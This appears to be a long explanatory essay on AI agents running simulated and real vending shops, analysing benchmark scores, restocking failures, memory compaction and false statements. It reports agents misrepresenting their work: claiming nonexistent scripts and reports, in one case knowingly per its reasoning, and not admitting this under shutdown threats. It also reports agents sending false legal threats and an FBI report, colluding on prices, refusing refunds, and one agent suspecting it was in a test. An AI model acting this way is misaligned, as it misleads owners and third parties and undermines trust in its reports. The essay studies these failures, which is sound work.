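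As an invented example, suppose a can of cola costs the agent $1.00 and has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of 10 and an elasticity of −1.5. It is a sunny Saturday in June, so *D* is 1.2, *M* and *W* are both 1.1, and *V* is 1, which together multiply sales by 1.452. The agent charges $2.50, which is 25% above the reference price, so the price factor is 1 − 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Expected sales are 10 × 0.625 × 1.452, or about 9.1 cans. If the noise lowers that by 0.6, the machine sells eight cans, or five if the slot holds only five.

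Ignoring noise, the agent would make $13.61 that day at $2.50 a can, $14.52 at the reference price, and at most $14.82, by charging about $2.17. Overpricing the cola by 33 cents costs $1.21, while letting the slot run empty costs the whole $14.82. An agent in this simulation could get its prices somewhat wrong and still do well, but only if it kept restocking.

### A good average and some very bad runs

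Backlund and Petersson tested nine models from early 2025 or earlier. They also had one person who had no prior knowledge of the task run the machine for five hours through a chat window with the same tools. The table shows the human and five of the models.

| Shopkeeper | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 102 |
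| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 67, the whole run |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average final net worth was $2,217.93, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. The other two must have ended between $476, its worst result, and the $500 it started with, so the three profitable runs must have averaged about $3,375.

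The good runs were also less impressive than their scores. In the best one, Claude often ordered new goods when the machine ran low, even though it already had stock in storage. The score counted this accumulating stock at wholesale price, whether or not it would ever sell. Of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash.

The human's lower score partly reflects a shorter run. They gained $344.05 in 67 simulated days, or about $5.14 a day. At that rate they would have had about $1,137 after 124 days, roughly the average length of a Claude run. That is still half of Claude's average score. Claude noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the human missed. But the human kept selling to the end, while every model, on average, stopped selling before its run was over.

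### The delivery that had not arrived

The failures usually began when an agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. The supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent told the sub-agent to stock the machine. If the delivery was due later in the day, the sub-agent found nothing to stock and reported an error. The agent should have waited for the arrival email or checked the storage again that afternoon, but it treated the error as a crisis.

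Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. After the restocking failed, the model made a second mistake about the rules, believing that it would lose after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to an imaginary executive team and announced that the business had closed. Because the $2 fee was still being charged to its account, Claude concluded that someone was stealing from it and emailed the FBI to report "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime".

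Whenever an agent stopped using its tools, the system told it to continue its mission. Claude replied that the business was dead and was now solely a law enforcement matter. Later it said the business did not physically exist, and its final message was blank. By Claude's count, the thieves had taken $24, which was twelve days' fees, and $476 remained, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

Claude's worst score was also $476, so this was almost certainly the run that produced it. The owner's balance fell by only $24, but the agency loss was much larger, because the human finished $368 ahead of Claude with the same tools.

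In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini made the same mistake about a delivery and tried to find someone who could resolve the problem. It then began writing that it was "advancing the simulation to the next day" without using the tool that would do so, and continued this way for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. Only tools moved the clock, so presumably no simulated time passed during those messages.

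Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed him daily threats of legal action, at first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's. By then the goods had long since arrived, and Haiku was demanding $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order. With a real supplier, these emails would have harmed a third party and might also have lost the owner a trading partner.

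One agent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered after declaring its business a failure. It spent hundreds of messages doing nothing useful, at one point offering to write a screenplay about a conscious vending machine. The system's repeated messages telling it to continue did not prompt it to check the date of an arrival email already in its inbox. When it eventually reread the email, it noticed that the supplier had sent it after the failed attempt to restock. It told the sub-agent to try again and began to make sales.

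### Why they did not check again

These agents have trouble recovering from an early mistake because the model rereads its own recent messages at every step before deciding what to do next. After it has sent a dozen emails about a failed business, much of what it reads describes a failed business, and it can easily miss a routine delivery notice. Something similar happened in Claudius's identity episode, when one false claim led to others.

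Research on other long tasks fits this explanation. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and collected 23,392 attempts. The models succeeded 76% of the time on tasks that take a person five minutes or less, and 52% of the time on tasks that take two hours or more.

Longer tasks offer more chances to fail, so some decline is inevitable. If the risk in each part of a task were independent, a model that completes a short task with probability *p* would complete one *n* times as long with probability

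*p*^*n*

One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks. Raising that rate to the fourth power gives an expected 33% on tasks four times as long, but the model managed only 22%. Khanal and colleagues infer that errors come in clusters, because a model that has made an error tends to build on it instead of recovering. The inference is indirect, since long tasks may also be harder at each step. Success at document processing, however, hardly fell with length.

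They also found that two of the strongest models had the most breakdowns, which they identified by a sudden scatter in an agent's choice of tools. DeepSeek V3 broke down in 19% of its attempts at the longest tasks, while most of the weaker models almost never did. They attribute this to strong models trying ambitious plans that can go badly wrong, while weak ones follow simple routines that fail quietly. The measure would miss a run like o3-mini's, which repeated the same sentence instead of jumping between tools.

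### Whether memory was to blame

At the Stockholm café, Hanna Petersson suspected that Mona over-ordered because earlier orders had dropped out of its context window. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had already tested whether a lack of memory explained the failures in their simulation. They ran GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history, and the agents with more memory did worse. All three used the note-taking tools about equally often, so the agents with less memory did not compensate with better notes.

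The test used one fairly weak model and five runs at each size, so the ranking of the three sizes could easily change in a repeat. It still makes it unlikely that the agents failed simply because they could see too little. It is also little evidence about Mona's problem, which was buying the same thing twice, because these agents typically gave up over an order they remembered.

In their second test, Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents stopped selling around when their memory filled up. For each model, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day its history reached the 30,000-token limit. The correlation was 0.167, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none, and they concluded that growing input length could not by itself explain the decline.

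The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on nine averages, one of them extreme. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days on average, although its memory took 111 days to fill. Without that model, the correlation across the other eight is about 0.81. Even that correlation would not prove that full memories cause failure. An agent that does a lot each day fills its memory and uses up its 2,000 messages in fewer days, so both dates come early for the same reason.

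Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full and o3-mini for 34, so a full memory did not stop either of them. Three of the Gemini models stopped selling within a week of filling theirs, so losing older messages may have mattered for them. But in the typical failure, the agent misread an email only a few days old, which should still have been in its memory. The run that ended with Claude contacting the FBI lasted about 18 days, while Claude's memory took 51 days to fill on average.

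Latent Space introduced its interview with the two founders by promising to explain how long context windows drive agents into meltdown loops. That agrees with the result that GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory, which can include more of the agent's own panicked messages.

Notes did not help much either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad but never read them, although writing them may have helped it reason. Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a notepad whose contents the model saw at every step. On tasks longer than half an hour, the notepad improved none of the ten models and made six worse. The researchers suggest saving the agent's progress and restarting it with a fresh context window, but they had not yet tested this. A shopkeeper agent would then keep its stock list but lose old emails, such as those about the FBI.

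Backlund and Petersson also tested financial pressure by varying the daily fee. Raising GPT-4o mini's fee to $5 a day ended every run within 100 days. Abolishing the fee did not raise sales, and the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. A moderate fee may therefore keep an agent working, though the higher one only bankrupted it sooner. They did not report the obvious test of adding a sentence to the instructions to explain that goods may arrive in the afternoon.

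### Variation and motive

Nobody gained when these agents stopped working. They probably weren't trying to save effort, because Claude and Haiku kept writing long, furious emails after they had stopped running their shops.

The difference between runs is stronger evidence against a motive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same training, instructions and $500 in all five runs, but it multiplied the money several times over in three and sold little or nothing in the other two. A settled wish to avoid work or waste the owner's money should have appeared in most runs. A chance event, such as trying to restock before a delivery instead of after it, explains the pattern better.

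Other evidence links inconsistency with error. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents answering research questions averaged 2.0 to 4.2 different routes over ten attempts at the same question, and those that varied more failed more often. Hägele and colleagues found that even on a single programming task, attempts that took more actions than usual produced less consistent errors, though they scored about the same as the others.

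Low variation is much harder to interpret, because an agent that keeps failing in the same way also varies little. If a share *f* of an agent's runs fall short of the benchmark by the same amount and the rest meet it exactly, variance accounts for 1 − *f* of the average squared error. That is 60% for Claude, with its three good runs as the benchmark, and zero for an agent that fails every time. Khanal and colleagues found that their weakest models varied little on long tasks because they nearly always failed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's poor results in Vending-Bench were also fairly consistent, and its messages show that it had misunderstood a delivery.

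Averaging several attempts is a standard way to reduce inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 answers to the same exam question and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number combined. They doubt this would work for agents acting in the world, where actions usually can't be undone. A shop owner could ask five agents to vote on each order before placing it, at five times the cost, but could not average out mistakes in trades already made.

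### Five runs, one human and a formula

Five runs are enough to show that a model can fail badly, but they give only a rough idea of how often. Two failures in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The differences between the weaker models in the table could easily be due to chance.

The human benchmark is even weaker because it comes from a single run. The participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they repeated the task, which is plausible but untested. Someone who fails one time in five still has an 80% chance of getting through a single run. One careful person's result also doesn't show what an experienced vending operator would have earned, which would be closer to the standard of a competent, loyal manager.

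Some of the variation came from the simulation itself. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies and the sales formula added noise, so runs differed even with the same starting conditions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* avoids this problem by using simulated tools that always respond the same way. Noise in the suppliers' replies and in sales might explain the difference between $3,000 and $3,500, but it is a poor explanation for selling nothing, since the agent could have read the arrival emails.

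Vending-Bench simulated its customers with a formula whose key numbers a language model had made up. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead based its customers on six months of records from 99 real machines, which had sold about 220,000 items. Its model reproduced total sales in a later test period to within 0.7%. But the team also chose its own price elasticities and did not check them against real behaviour, so neither simulation is good evidence of how much a pricing mistake would cost a real shop. *AutoVend* also lists Vending-Bench as closed, which makes it harder for outsiders to repeat Vending-Bench's runs.

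The simulated customers also could not speak, so they never asked for a discount, claimed to be poor or forged a letter from the board. The simulation therefore could not measure eagerness to please, the weakness that hurt Claudius most. Claudius also had colleagues who noticed its mistakes and pointed them out, while the agents in Vending-Bench had only an automatic message telling them to carry on. The models in the 2025 test are long out of date. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* tracks newer ones on a harder version that lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers.

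## Later retail simulations: the errors that remain and what they cost

In November 2025, Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, a harder version of the simulation drawing on its experience with real machines. The new version adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent and customers who ask for refunds. The best models now keep the simulated shop running all year, so they mostly lose money through ordinary trading mistakes, such as overpaying for stock, leaving the machine empty or sending money to a fraudulent wholesaler.

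### A year among dishonest suppliers

The agent has the same job, starting cash and daily fee as before, but a run now lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, whereas the original stopped at 2,000. Andon Labs tells the agent that it works for the owner, a company called Vendings and Stuff, which will give it no help. The agent's job is to make the company as much money as possible.

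Some suppliers now try to exploit the agent by quoting unreasonable prices or by offering one deal and then substituting a worse one. Honest suppliers also charge as much as they can, so the agent has to haggle. Deliveries can run late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand costly refunds at any time. Andon Labs also gave the agent better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

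The score is now the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock no longer counts. If an agent spends $300 on cola in the last week and sells none of it, its score falls by $300. Under the old rule, its score would have stayed the same.

### What the best agents earn

Andon Labs runs each model several times and averages the final balances. It estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI. The table shows how close the best models have come to that figure, in order of release.

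| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $8,018 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | $10,937 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $16,484 | 26% |

Opus 5's July 2026 result was a record at the time, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon's figure was the highest score in mid-November and comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an account of an Andon Labs post by the Chinese outlet 新智元.

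The best score tripled in a year. Andon Labs fitted a straight line through earlier record-setting models and found that scores rose by $822 a month. At that pace, the best score would take nearly five years to rise from $16,484 to $63,000, though a straight-line projection is unreliable over so long a period.

If $63,000 is the right benchmark, even the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, has an agency loss of about $46,500. But that benchmark is an estimate of what a strategy could earn, not the result of an actual run. Other agents' results are a firmer standard because those agents earned them with the same tools. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $9,628 and placed 12th. It trailed Gemini 4 Carbon by $6,856, so its agency loss is at least that much.

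Small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is better. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5's average. Newer models sometimes do worse. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, nearly $2,000 less than Opus 5.

Model fees barely affect the ranking at the top. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After fees, Sol's average balance of $14,428 would leave the owner with $14,324, compared with $14,705 from Astra. Luna, the agent that ran the San Francisco boutique, ran up as much as Astra's yearly bill in about four days.

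Success in the simulation doesn't reliably carry over to real trade. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models devise and run real businesses, all 15 businesses had lost money.

### Overpaying and paying in advance

Andon Labs noticed that the best agents got good prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one of the first models to attempt the new simulation, did neither well. It overpaid for stock and made advance payments to suppliers that then went out of business.

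If an agent pays *c* in advance for each item and a share *f* of its orders never arrive, each item it receives really costs

*c* / (1 − *f*)

If one order in ten fails, a $1.00 can effectively costs $1.11, so the agent would save money by paying a reliable supplier any price below that. Prepayment therefore adds a small, steady cost as long as failures are rare and orders are small compared with the agent's cash.

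Overpaying usually costs more, because it reduces the profit on every sale. If an item sells for *p*, a good negotiator pays *c*, and another agent pays a fraction *x* more than that, the second agent loses this share of the profit:

*x* × *c* / (*p* − *c*)

If a can of cola sells for $2.50 and a good negotiator buys it for $1.00, the profit is $1.50. An agent that pays 40% more for the can makes $1.10, or 27% less. An agent that pays double makes 50 cents, or two-thirds less.

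The second case resembles the difference between two of Anthropic's models. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that its successor, Opus 4.8, accepted. Andon Labs compared Opus 4.8's mistakes to those of far weaker models. Opus 4.8 averaged at least $3,594 less than Opus 4.7, since it is missing from the company's top ten, where the lowest score is $7,343.

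Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, too. In the cola example from the original simulation, an empty slot cost the agent about twelve times as much as overpricing by 33 cents, so bad stocking can lose far more money than bad pricing. Opus 4.8 also charged too much in a version of the simulation where several agents compete at one location. It priced its Coke well above its rivals' and wrote about "premium positioning" when sales stopped.

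### The $9,000 membership

Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid a supplier more than $9,000 for a "membership".

The agent began that run with $500, so it must have earned more than $8,500 before it bought the membership, and it had apparently been running the shop well. Even if the membership halved wholesale prices, it would pay for itself only after the agent had ordered goods that would have cost $18,000 at the old prices. An agent that ends an average year with less than $7,343 is unlikely to buy that much.

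The ratio of thirty may depend heavily on this one run. If Andon Labs ran the model five times and counted the membership as fraud, the payment alone would add about $1,800 to the average loss per run. A ratio of thirty would then mean that Opus 4.7 lost at least $60 a run. The $1,800 is at most half the gap between the two models, so the rest must come from other fraud, worse prices and empty slots.

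The agent that held the Happy Hour in a real shop could cancel its orders and avoid most of the loss it had agreed to. Payments in the simulation are irreversible, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a web summary of the benchmark. An agent that discovers the next day that its membership is worthless can't get the $9,000 back. A real owner could have limited the damage with a spending cap, such as the $80 limit Claudius had at the Wall Street Journal.

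Only the fraudulent supplier gained from these payments. An impostor had similarly got another agent to offer MacBooks for $5, but this time the agent could spend from its bank account without going through anyone at Andon Labs.

### An agent that trusted nobody

Claude Fable 5.2 had the opposite problem. It recognized that it was in a test and recalled reading in the original paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap, customers' complaints as exam questions, and the people it traded with as possibly not real.

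新智元 points out that some of these suspicions were right, since Andon Labs' description of the simulation mentions suppliers that cheat or close and customers who demand refunds. But Fable 5.2 became too cautious. It placed only small orders and missed wholesale prices, and because it haggled poorly, it paid 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble remembering things.

Small orders are a poor defence against failed deliveries. Suppose an agent needs goods with a list price of $1,000, a supplier takes 20% off large orders, and any order has a 5% chance of never arriving. One large order costs $800 and loses the agent $40 on average, while ten $100 orders cost $1,000 and lose it $50. Splitting the order makes a total loss less likely, but that matters much more to an agent with $800 in the bank than to one with $8,000.

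An agent should test a new supplier with one small order, then order in bulk if the goods arrive. If the test order is $50, a fraudulent supplier can take no more than $50 before the agent finds out. Opus 4.8 would have saved a great deal of money by testing its suppliers this way, whereas Fable 5.2 seems never to have moved on to bulk orders.

Andon Labs thought reluctance to take risks explained only part of Fable 5.2's low score. Its final balance, minus the $500 each began with, was about 43% lower than the leader's. Paying 40% too much would explain 27 percentage points of that gap at the cola prices above, and more if the usual margins were thinner.

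The agent's suspicion that it was being tested makes its score harder to interpret. An agent that expects every supplier to be a trick set by the examiner may trade more boldly in a real shop, where most wholesalers are honest, or it may be just as timid. Either way, remembering the paper should have helped it, because an agent that knows how the sales formula works can find the best price for an item with a few trials.

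### More reasoning and less memory

The result for Opus 4.8 was so surprising that Andon Labs ran the model again with less reasoning. Current models write reasoning text before they act, and users can choose how much. Opus 4.8 did much better on the "High" setting than on "Max", the highest, but still worse than Opus 4.7.

Andon Labs suggests that the extra reasoning made the agent forget more. Everything the agent reads and writes takes up space in its context window. When the window fills up, the software replaces older history with a summary, a step called compaction. On Max, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as on High and went through more than twice as many compactions. Each summary can leave out something useful, such as the price a supplier agreed to or the name of a supplier that took the money and sent nothing.

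These figures give a rough idea of what was filling the window. Let *R* be the amount of reasoning on High and *X* everything else, such as emails and sales reports. If compactions rise in proportion to the total text, and five times the reasoning exactly doubles them,

(*X* + 5*R*) / (*X* + *R*) = 2

which gives *X* = 3*R*. Reasoning would then make up a quarter of the text on High and five-eighths of it on Max. As the compactions more than doubled, the real shares were probably higher. On Max, the model was mostly pushing out its records of the business to make room for its own thoughts.

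An agent loses details quickly when its context is compacted often. If a fact has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten and a 12% chance of surviving twenty. An agent could avoid the loss by writing the fact in its notes, but Opus 4.8 used its notes badly. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept about a dozen overlapping ones, including two called "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN". An agent that had forgotten its first plan might well write a second under almost the same name, much as Mona bought gloves that it already had.

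Compaction is a plausible explanation, but it can't account for the whole difference between the models. Opus 4.7 on Max used about as much reasoning as Opus 4.8 on High, so it should have had about as many compactions, yet it did better. The rest of the difference must come from something else, such as Opus 4.8 being more willing to believe suppliers.

Changing the reasoning setting affects more than memory. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors become less consistent as they reason for longer, which could hurt an agent even if its context window never filled. Long reasoning may also cost the agent money. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent pays $100 for every million tokens it writes and has a context window of 69,000 tokens. If the charge covers reasoning, an agent that writes ten million tokens a year pays $1,000 and would finish $800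 behind one that makes the same trades but writes two million.

A better test would enlarge the context window while keeping the amount of reasoning the same. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window in the original benchmark, but it was a much weaker model. A second test could delete old reasoning but keep the emails, to show whether lost business records are the problem.

### Twenty machines and a simple rule

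Andon Labs designs Vending-Bench 2, runs it and publishes the scores, so results from other groups are a useful check. The most detailed come from Shi and colleagues, whose AutoVend simulation bases its customers on sales records from real vending machines. Several of them work at StepFun, a Chinese AI company, but they did not test any of its models.

In AutoVend, one agent runs 20 vending machines in factories, offices, campuses, housing blocks and commercial sites for 180 simulated days. It starts with 40,000 yuan, about $5,700 at seven yuan to the dollar, and chooses from 1,372 products. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse. A staff visit to move goods from there to a machine costs 35 yuan per machine per day. Stock expires after 30 or 90 days, and selling an expired item brings a fine of 1,000 yuan. The score is cash plus unexpired stock at cost.

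The main addition is the cost of visits. Visiting all 20 machines once a week for 180 days costs about 18,000 yuan, and visiting them every working day costs about 90,000. The agent has to visit often enough to keep the machines stocked without spending its profits on labour.

Shi and colleagues compared five models with a simple program that follows fixed rules. It restocks each machine weekly, drops products that don't sell and adjusts prices by trial. To decide how much to stock, it uses a standard formula from inventory theory, which says that the stock should be large enough to meet demand with probability

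*g* / (*g* + *h*)

where *g* is the profit missed on each item the shop is short of and *h* is the cost of each item left over. If a sale earns 60 cents and a leftover item costs 20 cents, the shop should have enough stock to meet demand three times out of four.

This program is a good benchmark for measuring agency loss because it has no interests of its own and uses only information that the agents could also look up. It may still have an advantage, since the same researchers designed both the program and the simulated world.

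The table shows each model's average results over three runs. The last column is the researchers' daily estimate of profit lost through poor pricing, multiplied by 20 machines and 180 days.

| Shopkeeper | Final net assets (yuan) | Compared with the program | Average shelf space filled | Profit lost through pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | +98,380 | 89% | 108,600 |
| Rule-based program | 210,970 | – | 65% | 15,600 |
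| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | −62,540 | 61% | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | −77,050 | 82% | 15,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | −107,930 | 32% | 4,800 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | −119,450 | 42% | 11,800 |

All 15 runs ended with more money than they started with, so none of the agents broke down completely, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had when it wrote to the FBI. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs.

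GPT-6.1 Sol made 309,350 yuan, so a competent manager could have made at least that much. Measured against that figure, Claude Sonnet 5.5's agency loss is about 206,000 yuan rather than 108,000.

GPT-6.1 Sol was also by far the most expensive model, at roughly $240 a run compared with $3 for DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek earned far more per dollar of fees, but an owner with 20 machines would still prefer GPT-6.1 Sol, because the extra $240 or so brought in about 175,000 yuan, or $25,000.

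### Good prices on empty shelves

Claude Sonnet 5.5 priced better and wasted less stock than any other shopkeeper, but it finished far behind the program because it kept too little on its shelves. Its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days, often while the warehouse held goods that would have sold there.

In AutoVend, an emptier machine also attracts fewer customers. Each product's appeal is proportional to the square root of how full the machine is, so goods in a quarter-full machine are half as attractive as those in a full one. Shi and colleagues chose the square root rather than estimating it from the sales records, so the exact effect on sales depends on their assumption, though any reasonable assumption would make an empty machine sell nothing.

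GPT-6.1 Sol had the opposite weakness. It lost roughly 108,600 yuan through poor pricing, slightly more than the amount by which Claude Sonnet 5.5 trailed the program. It still won easily because it stocked the right products and kept its machines nearly full. The pricing estimate holds stock fixed, so it overstates the gain from better prices if those prices would have emptied the machines sooner. It also makes Claude Sonnet 5.5 look better at pricing than it was, because an agent with little stock has few products to misprice.

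Understocking occurred in both simulations. Opus 4.8 left its machine mostly empty, Fable 5.2 ordered too little at a time, and Sonnet 5.5 left goods in the warehouse. All three are Claude models, but the evidence for a common cause is weak because Opus 4.7 kept its machine well stocked.

### Mistakes the agents repeated

Shi and colleagues also read through the agents' records and describe four kinds of mistake, without claiming to know how common they are.

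On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to send 49 batches of goods to seven sites. The warehouse held 4,701 items, but not enough of any product the agent requested, so the system rejected all 49 requests. The agent ended the day and waited for its next delivery. In another run, the same model placed the same order for 21 products six times in about five weeks, although some of them had not sold at all. It bought 80 more of one product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse and was paying about 65 yuan a day to store them.

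DeepSeek's model paid 35 yuan to visit a campus machine that had earned 5.14 yuan in gross profit since the previous day's visit, and it added four items. If the agent had waited about a week, gross profit at that rate would have covered the cost of the visit.

On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when only three were left. The system refused, and the agent sent the three units to one site. Five days later it made the same four requests and corrected them the same way. The researchers see this as a failure to turn a correction into a lasting policy. Claudius similarly abolished its discount codes but was offering them again within days.

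The agents could have recorded these lessons in a notebook that survived compaction, but few seem to have learned much. In 13 of the 15 runs, net assets grew more slowly per day from day 136 to day 165 than from day 16 to day 45, even though several agents had become better at pricing or avoiding waste. DeepSeek's model made more gross profit in the later period but spent most of the increase on storage and visits. Seasons and stock levels also changed over the six months, so the slower growth doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn.

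These losses are also more consistent from run to run than those in the original Vending-Bench. Variation between runs accounts for about 1% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's average squared error relative to the program's result and about 10% of Kimi K3's, compared with 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025. A habit of restocking too little explains Sonnet 5.5's consistent losses as well as a hidden aim would, and the agent gained nothing from its empty machines.

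The estimate of variation is rough because each model had only three runs in a single simulated world. All the runs used the same random seed, so the agents faced the same weather and holidays. The program's own results varied by only about 1% when the researchers tried other seeds.

### Supermarkets and online stores

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as managers of a simulated supermarket. The agent chooses suppliers and what to put on the shelves, sets prices, and deals with ageing stock, customer reviews and outside events. According to an earlier version of *RetailBench*, it must also handle late deliveries and returned goods, and decide what to look up and remember.

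Only a few of the models stayed in business for the full 180 days of the supermarket simulation. Even the best runs ended with much lower sales and net worth than an oracle, a program with access to information that the agents did not have. Comparing agents with the oracle exaggerates agency loss, because even an honest and competent manager could not have that information. AutoVend's program is therefore a fairer comparison.

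Zhang and colleagues trace the gaps to three weaknesses: agents did not gather enough evidence, made superficial decisions and had no consistent long-term policy. Claudius sold tungsten cubes below cost because it had not gathered enough evidence, and GLM-5.3-Flash showed something close to the third weakness in handling its four impossible requests. The agreement is some evidence that these weaknesses are not specific to one simulation, because Zhang and colleagues built a different kind of shop, with different goods and scoring.

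Several other groups built simulated online businesses in 2026, which Shi and colleagues compare. MerchantBench and StoreBench each give the agent a single online store. In MerchantBench, some results of a decision arrive quickly and others late, which makes it harder for the agent to tell which decision caused a loss. E-Commerce Bench has up to four stores that share a warehouse, and customers' payments take time to reach the agent's account. This benchmark also scores the agent separately on different parts of the job.

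Business Arena simulates one shop that sells across borders, and its designers attribute gains and losses to particular actions, because mistakes that cancel out don't show up in a final balance. An owner who looked only at net assets in AutoVend would think GPT-6.1 Sol was the best manager at everything, and would never learn that it was giving up about 600 yuan a day through its prices.

It is hard to work out how much each mistake cost, because one decision changes the value of the next. Suppose an agent overpays for 100 cans by 40 cents each, then lets the machine run empty and sells only 50 before the rest expire. Overpaying cost $40, and if the cans sell for $2.50, the 50 unsold ones cost another $125 in missed sales. Had the agent ordered only 50 cans at the same inflated price, it would have overpaid by $20 and lost nothing to expiry, but it would still have missed the other 50 sales.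 The cost of each mistake therefore depends on which one the researchers assume is corrected first.

Some of the costliest errors in Vending-Bench 2 could not happen in AutoVend, where agents buy from a catalogue at set prices and never deal with hagglers or fraudulent wholesalers. AutoVend's results therefore support Andon Labs' findings on empty machines and forgotten lessons, but they do not test its findings on gullibility.

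## False statements and price-fixing: which were errors and who gained

Several of the most capable models in Vending-Bench 2 also cheated others by inventing quotes from rival suppliers, refusing customers their refunds and agreeing with competitors to keep prices high. An owner may worry that an agent willing to lie to a supplier will lie to her too.

Agents have made false statements since the first month of Project Vend. Many were mistakes or inventions meant to satisfy whoever was asking, and some were lies told for profit. Any of these can be a fabrication, which is a false statement the agent made up. It is deceit only if the agent also knows the statement is false and uses it to mislead someone.

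### Mistakes and inventions

The agents in Andon Labs' office shops occasionally gave customers wrong information, for example about the progress of a special order. Andon Labs judged most of these errors unintentional. The right information had dropped out of the context window, or the agent had not checked with a tool. When someone pointed out the mistake, the agent apologised and corrected itself. The Venmo account that Claudius invented was probably a mistake too, since nothing suggests that it knew the account did not exist.

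Agents kept to other false statements through a good deal of questioning. Axel Backlund asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it was using Amazon without a visible browser. It replied that a script logged into the company's account, filled the cart and stopped at the last page so that a human could place the order. No such script existed. When Backlund asked for details, the agent gave a name for the script, its five inputs and a checkout link that would expire after 15 minutes. When he threatened to replace its model or shut it down, it offered to stop filling carts "to avoid confusion" but never admitted that it had not been filling any.

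Another agent, running on a small OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b, told Lukas Petersson that a pricing and finance team set the shop's prices. When he asked who was on it, the agent named four people who did not exist. Petersson also asked an agent running on this model for the latest monthly safety inspection report. There was no such report, but the agent sent him an invented link and a summary of the findings, including minor wear on the cabinet hinges. It also said it had emailed him a copy, though it had no way to send one.

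All three questions assumed something. Backlund asked how the agent was using Amazon, and Petersson asked who was on the pricing team and whether the agent had found the document yet. Asking the same agents whether they had a pricing team at all would be a useful comparison. If they said no, the made-up answers would look more like reluctance to contradict the questioner than a general habit of lying.

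Nobody made money from these false statements. Andon Labs wrote that nearly all the deception it had found was an agent making something up to please a customer. The owner could still be harmed. One customer was waiting for a $299 Apple Watch that the agent said needed only a click from a human, and a forged inspection report could leave a real electrical fault unrepaired.

### What the agents' reasoning reveals

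Andon Labs published the reasoning that gpt-oss-20b wrote before two of these replies. Before naming the pricing team, the model wrote that it had no actual names, that it should not fabricate "real names", and that it would choose generic ones. It may have intended these as placeholders, but Petersson could not have known that, because the reply presented them as the four people on the team.

The agent's reasoning about the inspection report is longer and more damning. It wrote that it did not have the file or know what was in it. It considered claiming to have emailed the report, noted that it could not send email, and decided it could make the claim anyway. At one point it wrote that it had to be honest and could not guarantee that the link was real, then added, "But it's fine."

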